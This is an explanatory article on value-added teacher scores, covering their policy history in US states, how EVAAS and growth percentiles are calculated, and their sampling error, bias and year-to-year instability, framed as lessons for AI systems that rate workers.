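# Lessons from value-added teacher scoring for AI systems that judge workers

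## What value-added scores are and how they came to affect teachers' jobs

A value-added score estimates how much more or less a teacher's pupils gained on tests than a statistical model predicted. The name comes from economics, where value added is the amount each stage of production adds to a product's worth, as Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff explain in their research review, *Value-Added Modeling* (2015). Tennessee began calculating such scores in the 1990s. Between 2009 and 2015, most other American states began requiring teachers' evaluations to include pupils' academic growth, and some school districts used the results to decide pay, tenure (lasting job protection) and dismissals. Employers in other fields now use machine-learning systems, including language models, to rate people's work, and this raises many of the difficulties that teachers met earlier with simpler statistical models.

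### Two poor ways to judge a teacher

School systems traditionally judged teachers by their pupils' test results and the principal's opinion.

Average test results mostly reflect which pupils a teacher has. As Koedel and colleagues point out, a pupil's score in May depends on initial ability, the family's contribution and every earlier year of school. One year with one teacher is a small part of that. A teacher in a prosperous suburb can have high averages after a mediocre year, while a teacher in a poorer area can do excellent work and have low ones.

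Principals' opinions had a different defect in that they hardly varied from teacher to teacher. In 2009 The New Teacher Project, a non-profit organisation, published *The Widget Effect*, a study named for the practice of treating teachers as interchangeable parts. According to a summary by the Virginia Department of Education, it found that most evaluations were perfunctory, gave teachers little useful feedback, had no consequences and rated nearly everyone satisfactory. Tennessee had already faced this problem. From 1984 its Career Ladder programme offered higher pay based partly on classroom observations, but according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026), it rewarded almost all teachers regardless of performance. The legislature closed it to new teachers in 1997.

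Studies have consistently found that teachers differ dramatically in how much their pupils gain, according to Koedel and colleagues. Reformers concluded that uniform ratings hid these large differences, and that test data could measure them if someone could remove the effect of who the pupils were.

### The idea in one example

A value-added score is the difference between a class's average test score and the average predicted from its pupils' earlier marks. Suppose two teachers, Alvarez and Brown, each teach mathematics to ten-year-olds. Alvarez's class averages 74 out of 100 on the spring test, and Brown's averages 61. Alvarez's pupils arrived with strong marks, and pupils across the state with the same earlier marks averaged 77 this spring, so Alvarez's value-added score is −3. Brown's pupils arrived behind, and pupils elsewhere with similar earlier marks averaged 56, so Brown's score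 is +5. Brown therefore ranks above Alvarez on value-added, even though Alvarez's class had the higher test average.

The software company SAS sells the best-known commercial version, EVAAS. SAS's *Reporting FAQs* describe it in much the same way, as a comparison of a group's actual growth with the growth expected from the average performance of similar pupils across the state. Real models use several years of scores and more elaborate statistics, which the next section describes. The central assumption is that earlier test scores can stand in for a pupil's whole history, and Koedel and colleagues say that they do so only "to a rough approximation".

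If three of Brown's pupils had flu on the day of the test and each scored 20 points lower as a result, the class average would fall by 3 points and Brown's score would drop from +5 to +2, although the teaching had not changed. This is sampling error, the chance variation that arises because a score rests on few pupils. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects lasting differences between people, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a reliability of 0.4, lasting differences account for 40 per cent of the variation among teachers' scores and the rest is noise.

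Bias is a separate problem. Suppose Brown's principal always gives Brown the pupils whose parents pay for tutors. If earlier scores do not fully capture the effect of the tutoring, Brown's score will be too high every year, and averaging ten years of data will not correct it. Koedel and colleagues cite half a dozen studies showing that pupils are not assigned to classrooms at random, even within one school, and they name bias and instability as the critics' two most prominent complaints. Nonrandom assignment alone does not prove bias, because a model that accounts for whatever drove the assignment can still produce fair scores.

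The professional standards for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, as Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models* (2023). The same scores can therefore be good enough for one use and too weak for another. Researchers comparing training programmes across hundreds of teachers can tolerate far more noise in each teacher's score than a superintendent deciding whether to dismiss a teacher.

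### Growth percentiles are a different measure

Many states instead use the student growth percentile, which news reports often confuse with value-added scores. It ranks a pupil among pupils with similar earlier scores, so a pupil at the 70th percentile did better this year than about 70 per cent of that group. The teacher's score is the average or median percentile of the class. If five pupils have percentiles of 35, 48, 52, 60 and 81, the median is 52.

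Damian Betebenner of the Center for Assessment, a non-profit that advises states on testing, developed the growth percentile method, which the Center (2026) calls the most widely used growth model in the United States. According to the Center's earlier guide for policymakers (2025), a growth percentile shows how a pupil's performance this year compares with that of academic peers. A value-added model controls for selected factors and then estimates whether the pupil grew more or less than expected.

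A growth percentile describes a pupil's rank without explaining it, while a value-added score estimates the teacher's effect. Some value-added models adjust for poverty, disability or attendance and others use only earlier scores, as Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues point out. Those that use only earlier scores rely on much the same information as a growth percentile. When a state includes a teacher's median growth percentile in a rating, as New Jersey has done, it also treats a description of pupils as an estimate of the teacher's effect.

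### From a 1917 warning to a federal competition

People wanted to judge teachers by results long before value-added statistics existed. A review by Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues starts with a 1917 article in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, in which Pittenger discussed how to measure teachers. Pittenger thought a school could judge teachers by their pupils' results, by how they conducted lessons, or by their training and natural ability. Pittenger believed results would be the ideal basis if a school could measure everything teaching produces and separate one teacher's contribution from the total, but considered both impossible at the time. The article warned against "a mathematical exactness of procedure which is clearly impossible in this field".

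Value-added models are meant to isolate one teacher's contribution. They do not address Pittenger's other condition, because a yearly test in reading and mathematics still covers only part of a teacher's job. Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues observe that this gap has received less attention in evaluation policy.

William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee, made the attempt practical in the 1980s by working out how to follow individual pupils' scores from year to year and estimate each teacher's effect on them. A 1992 state law adopted the method as the Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System, or TVAAS, and Sanders later took it to SAS, which sells it to other states as EVAAS. For almost two decades the consequences for individual Tennessee teachers were mild. State law barred the use of pupils' test data in a teacher's evaluation until three complete years of data existed,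 which gave some protection against sampling error. The legislature removed that limit in January 2010.

It did so to support a bid for federal money. The Obama administration launched Race to the Top in 2009, as part of the economic stimulus, to have states compete for school-reform grants. A state could improve its chances by promising more rigorous evaluation of teachers. More than 35 states applied, many of them passed laws to strengthen their applications, and 19 received a total of over $4 billion, according to Education First's *Following Through on What We Started* (2015). Tennessee won about $500 million.

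A second federal policy reached states that had won no grant money. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every pupil to perform at grade level in reading and mathematics by 2014, a target that no state was going to meet. The administration offered waivers, but to get one, a state had to commit to linking teachers' evaluations to pupils' achievement (Education Week, 2017). Most states accepted. The number of states using data on pupils' growth in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 at the end of 2015. Over roughly the same years, the number requiring districts to consider evaluations in tenure decisions rose from none to 23, according to Education Next's *The Teacher Evaluation Revamp, In Hindsight*.

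These are counts of rules, and practice lagged well behind. In spring 2012 Hallgren, James-Burdumy and Perez-Johnson interviewed officials from 49 states and the District of Columbia for *State Requirements for Teacher Evaluation Policies Promoted by Race to the Top* (2014). Early Race to the Top winners required an average of 3.7 of the eight policies that the competition favoured, while states without grants required 2.2. Only five states tied performance-based pay to evaluation results. Nevada passed its law in 2011 but years later had not begun to count the test data.

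The new systems also did little to change the uniform ratings that had prompted them. For *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (2017), Kraft and Gilmour collected ratings from 24 states that had adopted major reforms. In the vast majority of these states, fewer than 1 per cent of teachers received the lowest rating. The share rated above proficient varied more, from 6 to 62 per cent depending on the state.

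In December 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act. Brookings' *Reading the tea leaves* explains that the new law returned teacher evaluation to the states and prohibits the federal government from using waivers or grants to require growth measures.

### Where the scores still count

States then began to drop the requirement to count pupils' growth in teacher evaluations, some after lawsuits and some after changes of government. The most consistent record comes from the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a research and advocacy group that favours the requirement. It counted 43 states with the requirement in 2015 and 34 in 2019. Between those dates, ten states and the District of Columbia dropped it, and Alabama and Texas adopted it, according to THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo* (2019). NCTQ's *State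 of the States 2022* (2022) counted 30 states with it. A later, undated NCTQ page, *Teacher Evaluation*, lists 21 states without the requirement, which leaves 29 with it.

Fewer than 30 states use value-added scores, because a "growth measure" can instead be a target that a teacher and principal agree on in September and check in May. A value-added model normally needs a statewide test, and in 2022 only 23 states required or explicitly allowed state test results in evaluations. The count of 30 is also debatable. NCTQ's *Do states require student growth data to be included in teacher evaluations?* lists Texas as requiring growth data, whereas Tennessee's 2026 survey of other states describes the data as a possible source of evidence that Texas districts need not use.

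Among the states that kept the scores, Tennessee has tied them most closely to teachers' careers. For a teacher with an individual growth score, 60 per cent of the annual evaluation comes from pupils' results, with 35 per cent from growth, chiefly TVAAS, and 25 per cent from other measures of achievement. Teachers without their own growth score are given a school-wide or district-wide one, which carries less weight. To earn tenure, a teacher must receive one of the top two of five ratings in each of the last two years of a five-year probation. In 2024–25, 23 districts also used the overall rating to award bonuses. The rules apply to large city districts as well as small rural ones. Memphis-Shelby County Schools, the state's largest district, observes lessons with its own rubric but calculates the overall rating within the state system.

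Florida requires every district to base at least a third of a teacher's evaluation on pupils' performance, though districts may choose whether to measure growth or achievement. In late 2024, the Louisiana Administrative Code set the share at half and required a value-added model wherever one was available. Louisiana began using a new evaluation system, LEADS, statewide in 2025–26. A 2024 New York law ended the requirement that districts consider test scores, but the New York State Education Department lets them keep their old plans until 2031–32.

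Some states calculate scores for teachers without requiring anyone to act on them. The South Carolina Department of Education's *South Carolina Teacher VA Technical Report* (2025) describes value-added models for English and mathematics teachers in 2024–25, although by 2022 the state no longer named its tests as a required or permitted part of evaluations. Mills's survey *Student Growth Models* (2025) found that all fifty states track pupils' growth and that nearly half use growth percentiles as their main method. Since 2015, states have disagreed about whether to put the results in teachers' personnel files.

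Districts can also use the scores where no state rule requires it, so the national counts probably understate use. Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few local agencies had stopped using the models.

### Why this record matters for AI scores

AI worker scoring, the use of machine learning to rate people's work, raises a problem that Alvarez and Brown would recognise. A call-centre agent who handles the angriest customers will have worse results than one who handles routine queries, so a fair score requires predicting what an ordinary agent would have achieved with the same calls. The score may be based on only a few dozen calls. Someone then has to choose a cut-off and decide what happens to the agents who score below it.

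For teachers, outsiders have examined each of those steps in unusual detail. Public employers ran the systems under published rules, and the scores covered teachers in dozens of states. Because states changed their rules in different years, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2025), could compare states that adopted the reforms early with those that adopted them late and estimate how the reforms affected pupils. Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues found 75 articles in leading journals that debated whether the scores could support the ways people used them. Much of that research appeared only after states had written the scores into law.

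## How a value-added score is calculated

The calculation begins with a list of which teacher taught which pupils and ends with one number per teacher. Statisticians have to make choices at each step, and some of those choices change which teachers rank near the bottom.

### Matching pupils to teachers

A pupil who spends the whole year with one teacher is easy to match to that teacher. Matching is harder when pupils change schools during the year or have two mathematics teachers. SAS handles shared teaching by letting each teacher claim a percentage of the responsibility. In the company's example, two teachers claim 80 and 20 per cent of the responsibility for a fifth-grader, and the pupil's mathematics result counts towards their scores in those proportions.

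Some pupils then drop out of the data because they lack a test score. Kersting, Chen and Stigler (2013), in *Value-added Teacher Estimates as Part of Teacher Evaluations*, studied fifth-grade mathematics teachers in a large Californian district. They started with 208,137 pupils and kept 161,811 after removing incomplete records and teachers who had changed schools. They note that an elementary class may have 20 to 30 pupils, but a teacher's score for a single year is often based on only 10 to 15 because of missing data.

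Missing pupils also bias the score if the weakest are the most likely to be missing. Karl, Yang and Lohr (2013) point out in *A Correlated Random Effects Model for Nonignorable Missing Data in Value-Added Assessment* that a teacher could raise the class average, and so their own rank, by discouraging weak pupils from taking the test.

Tests for different ages use different point scales, so statisticians usually convert all scores to a scale on which the average pupil is at 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, a pupil at +1 has outscored about 84 per cent of the others.

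### The standard equation

Most value-added models are versions of one equation. Leaving out some detail from the form that Koedel and colleagues give, it is:

**Y = β₀ + β₁P + β₂X + θ + ε**

- **Y** is the pupil's test score this year.
- **P** is the same pupil's score last year.
- **X** is a characteristic of the pupil, such as family poverty, disability or limited English. Real models have several, each with its own weight.
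- **β₀, β₁ and β₂** are numbers that a computer estimates from all the pupils' records. β₀ is a starting level, β₁ is the weight on last year's score, and β₂ is the weight on the characteristic.
- **θ** (theta) is the teacher effect, the amount by which this teacher raises or lowers a pupil's score. It is the same for the whole class, and the value-added score is an estimate of it.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the error, meaning everything else that affected the result, from trouble at home to a lucky guess.

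Many models also include features of the class or school, such as the average earlier score of a pupil's classmates.

Koedel and colleagues report that β₁ is typically between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, a pupil who scored +1.0 last year is predicted to score +0.7 this year, because very high scores are usually partly due to luck. If the pupil then scores +0.8, the gap is +0.1, which helps the teacher. A simpler version, the gain-score model, fixes β₁ at 1, so it predicts +1.0 for the same pupil. The gap is then −0.2, which hurts the teacher.

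Errors in last year's test scores make the estimated β₁ too small, so predictions for strong pupils come out too low and their teachers look better than they are. Sanders warns in *Comparisons Among Various Educational Assessment Value-Added Models* that this error can severely bias regression models but only adds noise to a simple average of gains. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Technical Report on the Wisconsin Value-Added Model* (2025) describes a model for scoring schools that corrects β₁ using the known reliability of the earlier tests. To limit the problem, SAS's regression model leaves out pupils with fewer than three earlier scores. Errors in this year's scores need no such correction because a pupil's luck on the day is unrelated to earlier scores.

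The weights are also hard to estimate. If the best teachers tend to teach the richest pupils, a model that leaves out the teacher will attribute some of the effect of their teaching to family income. Koedel and colleagues compare two procedures. Estimating teacher effects and weights together can correct too little for pupils' circumstances, while predicting scores first and averaging the gaps afterwards can correct too much. *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions* (Deeb, 2021) describes a widely used compromise. Researchers estimate the weights by comparing pupils who have the same teacher, so that differences between teachers cannot distort them. They then use the weights to calculate each pupil's gap, which still includes the teacher's effect.

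### From pupils' gaps to a teacher's score

In a simplified, invented example, a teacher's 25 pupils scored an average of 0.25 standard deviations below their predicted scores, so the class average gap is −0.25.

As Deeb explains, this average contains the teacher's effect plus the average of everything unmeasured about the pupils, which is where sampling error comes in. Suppose that the gaps of individual pupils with the same teacher have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the class average, is that figure divided by the square root of the number of pupils:

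**0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.10**

A range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from −0.45 to −0.05, so the teacher could be far below average or barely below it. The standard error of 0.10 used here is realistic, since Kersting and colleagues found averages of 0.10 for teachers with 20 pupils and 0.084 for those with 30. But it understates the uncertainty because it leaves out anything that affects the whole class at once, such as a disruptive pupil.

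The last step is shrinkage, which pulls the score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. Suppose that the true effects of teachers have a standard deviation of 0.15. The reliability of the scores is then:

**0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.0225 ÷ 0.0325 = 0.69**

The shrunken score is 0.69 × −0.25, or −0.17. The other 31 per cent of the weight goes to the average teacher's score, which is 0. If the estimate is right, a pupil who would have finished at the state's 50th percentile with an average teacher would finish at about the 43rd with this one.

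The same class average leads to different scores when it rests on different numbers of pupils:

| Pupils | Average gap | Standard error | Reliability | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.25 | 0.16 | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| 25 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| 75 | −0.25 | 0.06 | 0.87 | −0.22 |

Shrinkage can also change how teachers rank. A colleague with 10 pupils and an average gap of −0.30 would get a shrunken score of −0.14 and rank above the teacher in the example, despite a worse raw result.

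Shrinkage is meant to correct for the extreme averages that small groups produce by chance. Without it, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explains, small schools would appear too often among both the best and the worst. SAS presents it as a protection for teachers, each of whom counts as average until there is enough data to indicate otherwise. Koedel and colleagues note that shrinkage also introduces its own bias, since outstanding and very poor teachers with tiny classes will usually get scores that are too close to average. They also cite two studies in which shrinkage brought only limited gains in accuracy.

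Many systems compare a teacher's score with its standard error before calling the teacher above or below average, so the result depends heavily on the number of pupils. Kersting and colleagues kept every teacher's score the same and changed only the standard error to reflect different numbers of pupils. The share of teachers who differed significantly from average was 24 per cent at 10 pupils and 55 per cent at 50.

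### With or without pupils' characteristics

States disagree about whether the equation should include pupil characteristics (X). Wisconsin's model includes gender, race, poverty, disability, migrant status and command of English. Florida also adjusts for pupil characteristics under its Department of Education's rules, and it attributes part of each pupil's gap to the teacher and part to the school. According to the department, Florida's model came from a committee of 27 people, including teachers, administrators and parents, who considered eight types of model.

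SAS normally uses test scores alone. It argues that each pupil serves as "his or her own control" because, if poverty held a pupil back in every earlier year, the earlier scores already reflect it. The company cites a 2004 study by researchers from SAS and Vanderbilt University, who concluded that adding demographic variables did little to improve SAS's approach.

Adjusting for pupils' characteristics can also distort a teacher's score. Kersting and colleagues give the example of a school that sends pupils who are learning English to teachers with special training. A model that adjusts for those pupils' characteristics may treat part of the teachers' skill as a feature of the pupils. In their own data, the choice of model made little difference to how well it predicted pupils' results. A model with one year of earlier scores accounted for 68 per cent of the variation, and one with two years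 of scores plus pupils' characteristics accounted for 72 per cent.

### How EVAAS links several years of scores

EVAAS is a family of models. For tests that pupils take every year, such as reading and mathematics in grades three to eight, SAS uses what it calls the multivariate response model, which analyses all of a pupil's scores, across years and subjects, in one set of equations. SAS publishes these equations but not the program code.

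Missing data is one reason for the complexity. SAS illustrates this with ten invented pupils whose average gain from one year to the next is 5.80 points. If two pupils lack this year's score and two others lack last year's, the average gain of the remaining six is 3.97. Subtracting the average of all available old scores from the average of all available new ones gives 9.57. SAS's method uses the relationship between old and new scores to estimate what both averages would have been if no scores were missing, and in this example the resulting gain is about 5.8. The method still assumes that the pattern of missing scores contains no information about the teacher, an assumption that Karl and colleagues question.

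SAS calls the teacher version of the model "layered". A pupil's fifth-grade score equals the state or district average, plus the effects of the pupil's third-, fourth- and fifth-grade teachers, plus error. Each earlier teacher's effect carries forward in full.

Suppose Tommy scored 4 points above the state average in third grade with teacher A, 4 above in fourth grade with teacher C, and 1 above in fifth grade with teacher E. Ignoring error and shrinkage, A's effect is +4. C's effect is 0 because Tommy stayed 4 points above average, and E's is −3 because he fell to 1 point above. If the district then finds a marking mistake and corrects the third-grade score to 1 point above average, A's effect falls to +1 and C's rises to +3, although C's teaching and Tommy's fourth-grade score have not changed.

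In the real model Tommy is one pupil among thousands, so the correction would change each score only slightly, but it would affect more teachers because the model estimates all the teachers' effects together. A change in C's estimate alters what the model attributes to the later teachers of C's other pupils, including teachers who never taught Tommy. SAS also uses the correlations between a pupil's scores in different subjects, so a mathematics result can affect a reading teacher's estimate.

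The assumption that effects carry forward in full may be wrong. If much of what A taught fades by the following spring, A's former pupils will seem to fall behind in fourth grade, which may lower C's score. Karl and colleagues use a more general model that separately estimates each teacher's effect on pupils in the current year and in later years.

For tests that pupils do not take every year, such as science, SAS uses a simpler model. It predicts each pupil's score from all of that pupil's earlier results, giving the most relevant tests the most weight, and then estimates teacher effects from the difference between predicted and actual scores. According to a SAS description of the version for Utah, the company calculates predictions from the same year's results rather than setting a target before the test. The standard is therefore relative, so if every teacher in the state improved by the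 same amount, no teacher's score would rise.

States and districts have tied tenure, retention and bonuses to EVAAS results, but researchers have given the models little attention, according to *Understanding and evaluating the SAS EVAAS Univariate Response Model* (Vosters, Guarino and Wooldridge, 2018). Texas now uses the approach to check districts' own measures of pupils' growth, which officials can compare with two statewide prediction models (SAS, 2024). The Texas Education Agency's *Texas VAM* describes reports of the percentage of each teacher's pupils who met or exceeded expected growth. This percentage leaves out how far each pupil was from the prediction, so a teacher with 13 pupils just above their predictions and 12 far below would be at 52 per cent.

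### How growth percentiles differ

A student growth percentile comes from quantile regression, which Karl and colleagues identify as the method behind the Colorado Growth Model. Ordinary regression predicts one score for pupils with a given history, while quantile regression estimates the whole range of scores such pupils achieve. Suppose that, among pupils who scored 60 last year, a quarter score below 55 this year, half below 63 and three quarters below 70. A pupil from that group who scores 70 is at the 75th percentile, and one who scores 63 is at the 50th.

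When a state takes the median for a class, a median from 10 pupils counts the same as one from 75 unless the state sets a minimum number of pupils or adds a standard error.

### Changing the model and changing the test

Kersting and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by scoring the same teachers in several ways. They classed 3,651 teachers as significantly below average, about average or significantly above average. For one year's pupils, they compared four versions of the model, with one or two years of earlier scores and with or without pupils' characteristics. The scores had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other, where 1 means complete agreement. Even so, 16 per cent of the teachers changed category depending on the version, because a tiny change in score is enough to move a teacher who is close to a boundary.

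The number of pupils mattered more. Using the standard error for 50 pupils instead of 10 moved 32 per cent of teachers into a different group, and using the one for 20 instead of 10 moved 14 per cent. Across all 14 combinations of model, year and number of pupils, 34 per cent of teachers changed group at least once. Some of those changes may reflect real improvement or decline, since the comparison included different years. The study's data were unusually complete, so models might differ more in a district with patchier records.

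Changing the test affected scores much more than changing the model. Papay (2011), in *Different Tests, Different Answers*, calculated value-added scores in a large urban district from three separate reading tests. The correlations between teachers' rankings on the different tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. At 0.58, rankings on one test account for about a third of the variation in rankings on another, and at 0.15 for about 2 per cent. Kersting and colleagues cite the study for its finding that the choice of test affected scores more than the choice of school and pupil characteristics in the model.

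Tests that measure the same skill can still agree poorly because of noise. Two scores with a reliability of 0.69 and unrelated errors would correlate at only 0.69 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Papay found that the timing of the tests and measurement error contributed substantially to the disagreement, and that differences in content did not explain it. Whatever the cause, a teacher whose job depends on the score could have ranked differently with a different reading test.

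### Test scores as a stand-in for good teaching

Nobody can observe a teacher's effectiveness directly, so EVAAS uses changes in test scores as a substitute. This is the central point Jacobs and Wallach (2021) make about EVAAS in *Measurement and Fairness*, where they use it as an example of a computer system that infers an unobservable quality from something observable. A teacher who persuades a pupil to stay in school, or teaches history well, gets no credit unless the tested subjects improve too. Jacobs and Wallach call the assumption that test scores fully capture effectiveness "a clear threat" to the validity of the measure.

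The layered model also assumes that a pupil's score is the state or district average plus the effects of current and earlier teachers, and nothing else. A teacher's effectiveness depends on their effects on all their pupils. The model allows for teachers sharing a pupil's time, and for a teacher being good at one subject and poor at another.

The claim about what determines a pupil's score is the most doubtful. SAS allows for influences outside school by letting one pupil's scores in different years be correlated through the error term. A steady advantage, such as well-educated parents, raises all of a pupil's scores, and the model can discount it. A new influence is harder to discount. If a pupil's parents hire a tutor in fifth grade, part of the improvement may count as the fifth-grade teacher's effect. Jacobs and Wallach also doubt that the effects of successive teachers simply add up.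 For example, a fourth-grade teacher's lessons on fractions may work only because the third-grade teacher taught division well.

Their evidence that the scores disagree with other measures of teaching is weaker. They cite Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents. One such case cannot show whether the score or the reviews were wrong, and principals had been giving nearly everyone good reviews.

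A better check is whether the scores predict anything beyond test results. Koedel and colleagues cite Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), who found that pupils of teachers with high value-added scores went on to earn more, were more likely to attend college and were less likely to have children as teenagers. This is good evidence that test gains reflect something valuable about teaching. But these are averages over very large numbers of pupils, and a measure can be informative on average while being badly wrong about a particular teacher.

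## Why the same teacher's score changes from year to year

If a teacher's score is wrong one year, it will often be different the next. Sheri Lederman, a New York teacher who later sued the state, had a growth score of 14 out of 20 one year and 1 the year after. Few teachers' scores change that much, but most change somewhat. The teaching may have changed, or the score may reflect something other than teaching, and it is impossible to tell which from one teacher's two scores. Several years of scores for thousands of teachers make it possible to partly separate the two explanations.

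### The three parts of a yearly score

Statisticians usually treat a teacher's score for one year as a sum:

**score = lasting effect + change specific to that year + sampling error**

The lasting effect is the part of a teacher's score that stays the same from year to year. Sampling error is chance variation in individual pupils' results. The remaining part covers anything that shifts a whole class's results for only one year, such as the teacher being ill for a month or having an unusually good year, or the test happening to concentrate on topics the teacher had stressed.

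Statisticians measure the size of each part by its variance, the square of its standard deviation, because the variances of unrelated quantities add up. In the example class of 25 pupils, lasting effects had a standard deviation of 0.15 and sampling error one of 0.10, which gave a reliability of 0.69. That calculation ignored class-wide changes. If they have a standard deviation of 0.12, the reliability becomes:

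**0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.12² + 0.10²) = 0.0225 ÷ 0.0469 = 0.48**

The shrunken score moves from −0.17 to −0.12. Adding pupils would help only a little. Even a class of thousands, with no sampling error, would reach a reliability of only 0.61, because one year contains only one class-wide shock.

The same fraction is the correlation between teachers' scores in two successive years. A teacher's two scores share only the lasting effect, because the pupils and the chance events are new each year. The variance common to both years is therefore the variance of the lasting effects, and dividing it by the total variance gives the correlation, which in the example is again 0.48. Researchers can use this correlation to estimate reliability without knowing how good any teacher is, if the noise is about as large in both years.

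McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, built their study on this split. They call the lasting share "stability" and use "reliability" for the lasting effect and the year's change together. They also warn that a lasting effect need not be the teacher's doing, because it includes any regular advantage, such as Brown's tutored pupils. A high correlation between years can therefore come from bias as easily as from accuracy. Even raw class averages would probably be very steady, because teachers tend to keep getting similar pupils.

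Researchers can isolate sampling error by splitting a teacher's pupils at random into two groups and scoring the teacher on each. Both groups have the same teacher, so little except chance could make the two scores differ. *How Stable Are Value-Added Estimates Across Years, Subjects and Student Groups?*, by Loeb and Candelaria, describes a study that did this and found correlations between the two scores of 0.7 in mathematics and 0.6 in reading.

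### What five Florida districts showed

McCaffrey and colleagues applied the split to mathematics teachers in Dade, Duval, Hillsborough, Orange and Palm Beach, five of the 20 largest school districts in the United States. They scored each teacher separately for each year from 2000–01 to 2004–05, and left out anyone with fewer than 15 pupils in a year. They used three models: the standard equation with pupils' characteristics, a gain-score version, and a version that compares each pupil's gain with the same pupil's gains in other years.

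The correlation between one year's scores and the next year's ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers and from 0.3 to 0.7 for middle-school teachers. Sampling error made up 30 to 60 per cent of the variation among scores. Lasting effects accounted for about half of the remaining variation in elementary schools and about 70 per cent in middle schools.

The standard equation was the least noisy of the three models. For four of the groups that McCaffrey and colleagues studied, it split the variation like this:

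| Teachers | Sampling error | Change specific to the year | Lasting effect | Correlation between successive years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dade, elementary | 24% | 32% | 44% | 0.46 |
| Duval, elementary | 30% | 42% | 28% | 0.30 |
| Dade, middle | 18% | 21% | 61% | 0.67 |
| Hillsborough, middle | 29% | 28% | 43% | 0.47 |

The last two columns come from separate calculations and nearly agree, as the arithmetic says they should.

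Middle-school scores were steadier partly because those teachers take several classes a day and so teach more pupils. In Dade, among teachers with 20 or more pupils, the average standard error was 0.11 in elementary school and 0.06 in middle school, where most of these teachers had many more than 20. For teachers with fewer than five pupils it was 0.44, larger than almost any plausible difference between two teachers.

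Teachers' added experience, training and degrees together explained less than 1 per cent of the year-specific changes in their scores in elementary schools and between 2 and 7 per cent in middle schools. McCaffrey and colleagues nonetheless thought that these changes reflected real ups and downs in teaching, largely because other occupations show similar ones. That reading is generous, because the changes include everything that is neither lasting nor sampling error.

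McCaffrey and colleagues were also suspicious of their steadiest scores. The standard equation and the gain-score model had almost the same sampling error, yet the standard equation's year-to-year correlations were higher by 0.10 to 0.14 in elementary schools and by about 0.23 in middle schools. Teachers' true lasting effects could not explain the gap, because both models scored the same teachers. The researchers concluded that some teachers were getting stronger pupils every year and that a single earlier test score did not capture this advantage.

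The choice of test also mattered, but with no clear pattern. Switching from a low-stakes national test to the one Florida used to grade its schools lowered the year-to-year correlation of elementary teachers' scores from 0.30 to 0.16 in Duval and raised it from 0.30 to 0.48 in Palm Beach.

Correlations of this size mean that teachers' rankings change a lot from year to year. Under the model that followed each pupil's gains, which was the noisiest, about a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were there again the next, and about one in ten had dropped to the bottom fifth. *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures* (Staiger and Kane, 2013) gives similar figures for a correlation of 0.35. About a third of the teachers in the top quarter would be there again a year later, and 10 per cent of those in the bottom quarter would move to the top quarter. If scores follow a bell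 curve, those figures should be nearer 40 and 12 per cent. Pure chance would make both 25 per cent.

### Averaging over several years

A district can reduce the noise by averaging. If the yearly changes and the sampling error in one year are unrelated to those in the next, averaging leaves the lasting variance alone and divides everything else by the number of years. With R for the reliability of one year's score and n for the number of years:

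**reliability of the average = R ÷ (R + (1 − R) ÷ n)**

If one year of data gives a reliability of 0.35, two years give 0.52, three give 0.62 and five give 0.73. The Florida results followed the same pattern because McCaffrey and colleagues estimated the yearly components and then applied the same formula to them. On average, reliability was 0.45 for elementary teachers and 0.56 for middle-school teachers with two years of data, and about 0.55 and 0.66 with three.

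Most of the benefit of using more years of data comes early. Loeb and Candelaria cite a study in which the correlation was 0.4 with one year of data and 0.6 with two, and another in which going beyond two years, up to six, added little. Each extra year changes the average less, and the teacher may have changed since the older data was collected.

Averaging scores over several years has drawbacks. A district that waits for three years of scores keeps a weak new teacher for three years, during which about 75 children pass through the classroom. Teachers who move between grades or take a year off may never build up enough data to get a score.

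An average also hides real change. Suppose a teacher's true effect is −0.15 in the first year, 0 in the second and +0.15 in the third. The three-year average is 0, so the teacher looks ordinary in the year when pupils are gaining the most. A teacher who is burning out and declining at the same rate also averages 0. McCaffrey and colleagues still expected the average to be closer to the truth for most teachers, but the case was weaker in elementary schools, where more of the variation was specific to the year.

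### How often an adequate teacher gets flagged

Reliability describes a whole set of scores, but a teacher facing dismissal is more likely to ask how often the system misjudges teachers like them. Schochet and Chiang worked this out in *Error Rates in Measuring Teacher and School Performance Based on Student Test Score Gains* (2010), a report for the US Department of Education. They modelled a system that uses a statistical test to compare each upper-elementary teacher with the average and flags those who score far enough from it. They derived formulas for the system's error rates and put in realistic values for how much pupils and teachers vary.

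Such a system can flag a teacher who is truly average (a false positive) or miss one who is well below average. A stricter cut-off makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. Schochet and Chiang found that when the two mistakes were equally likely, each happened about 35 per cent of the time with one year of data and about 25 per cent with three. The teachers the system missed were below average by about three months of learning in mathematics or four in reading.

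The improvement from 35 to 25 per cent is about what the extra data should produce. Suppose that with one year of data the cut-off lies 0.385 standard errors below the average. On a bell curve, a truly average teacher then falls below it 35 per cent of the time. Three years of data divide the standard error by the square root of three, so the same cut-off lies 0.67 standard errors below the average, and the chance drops to 25 per cent.

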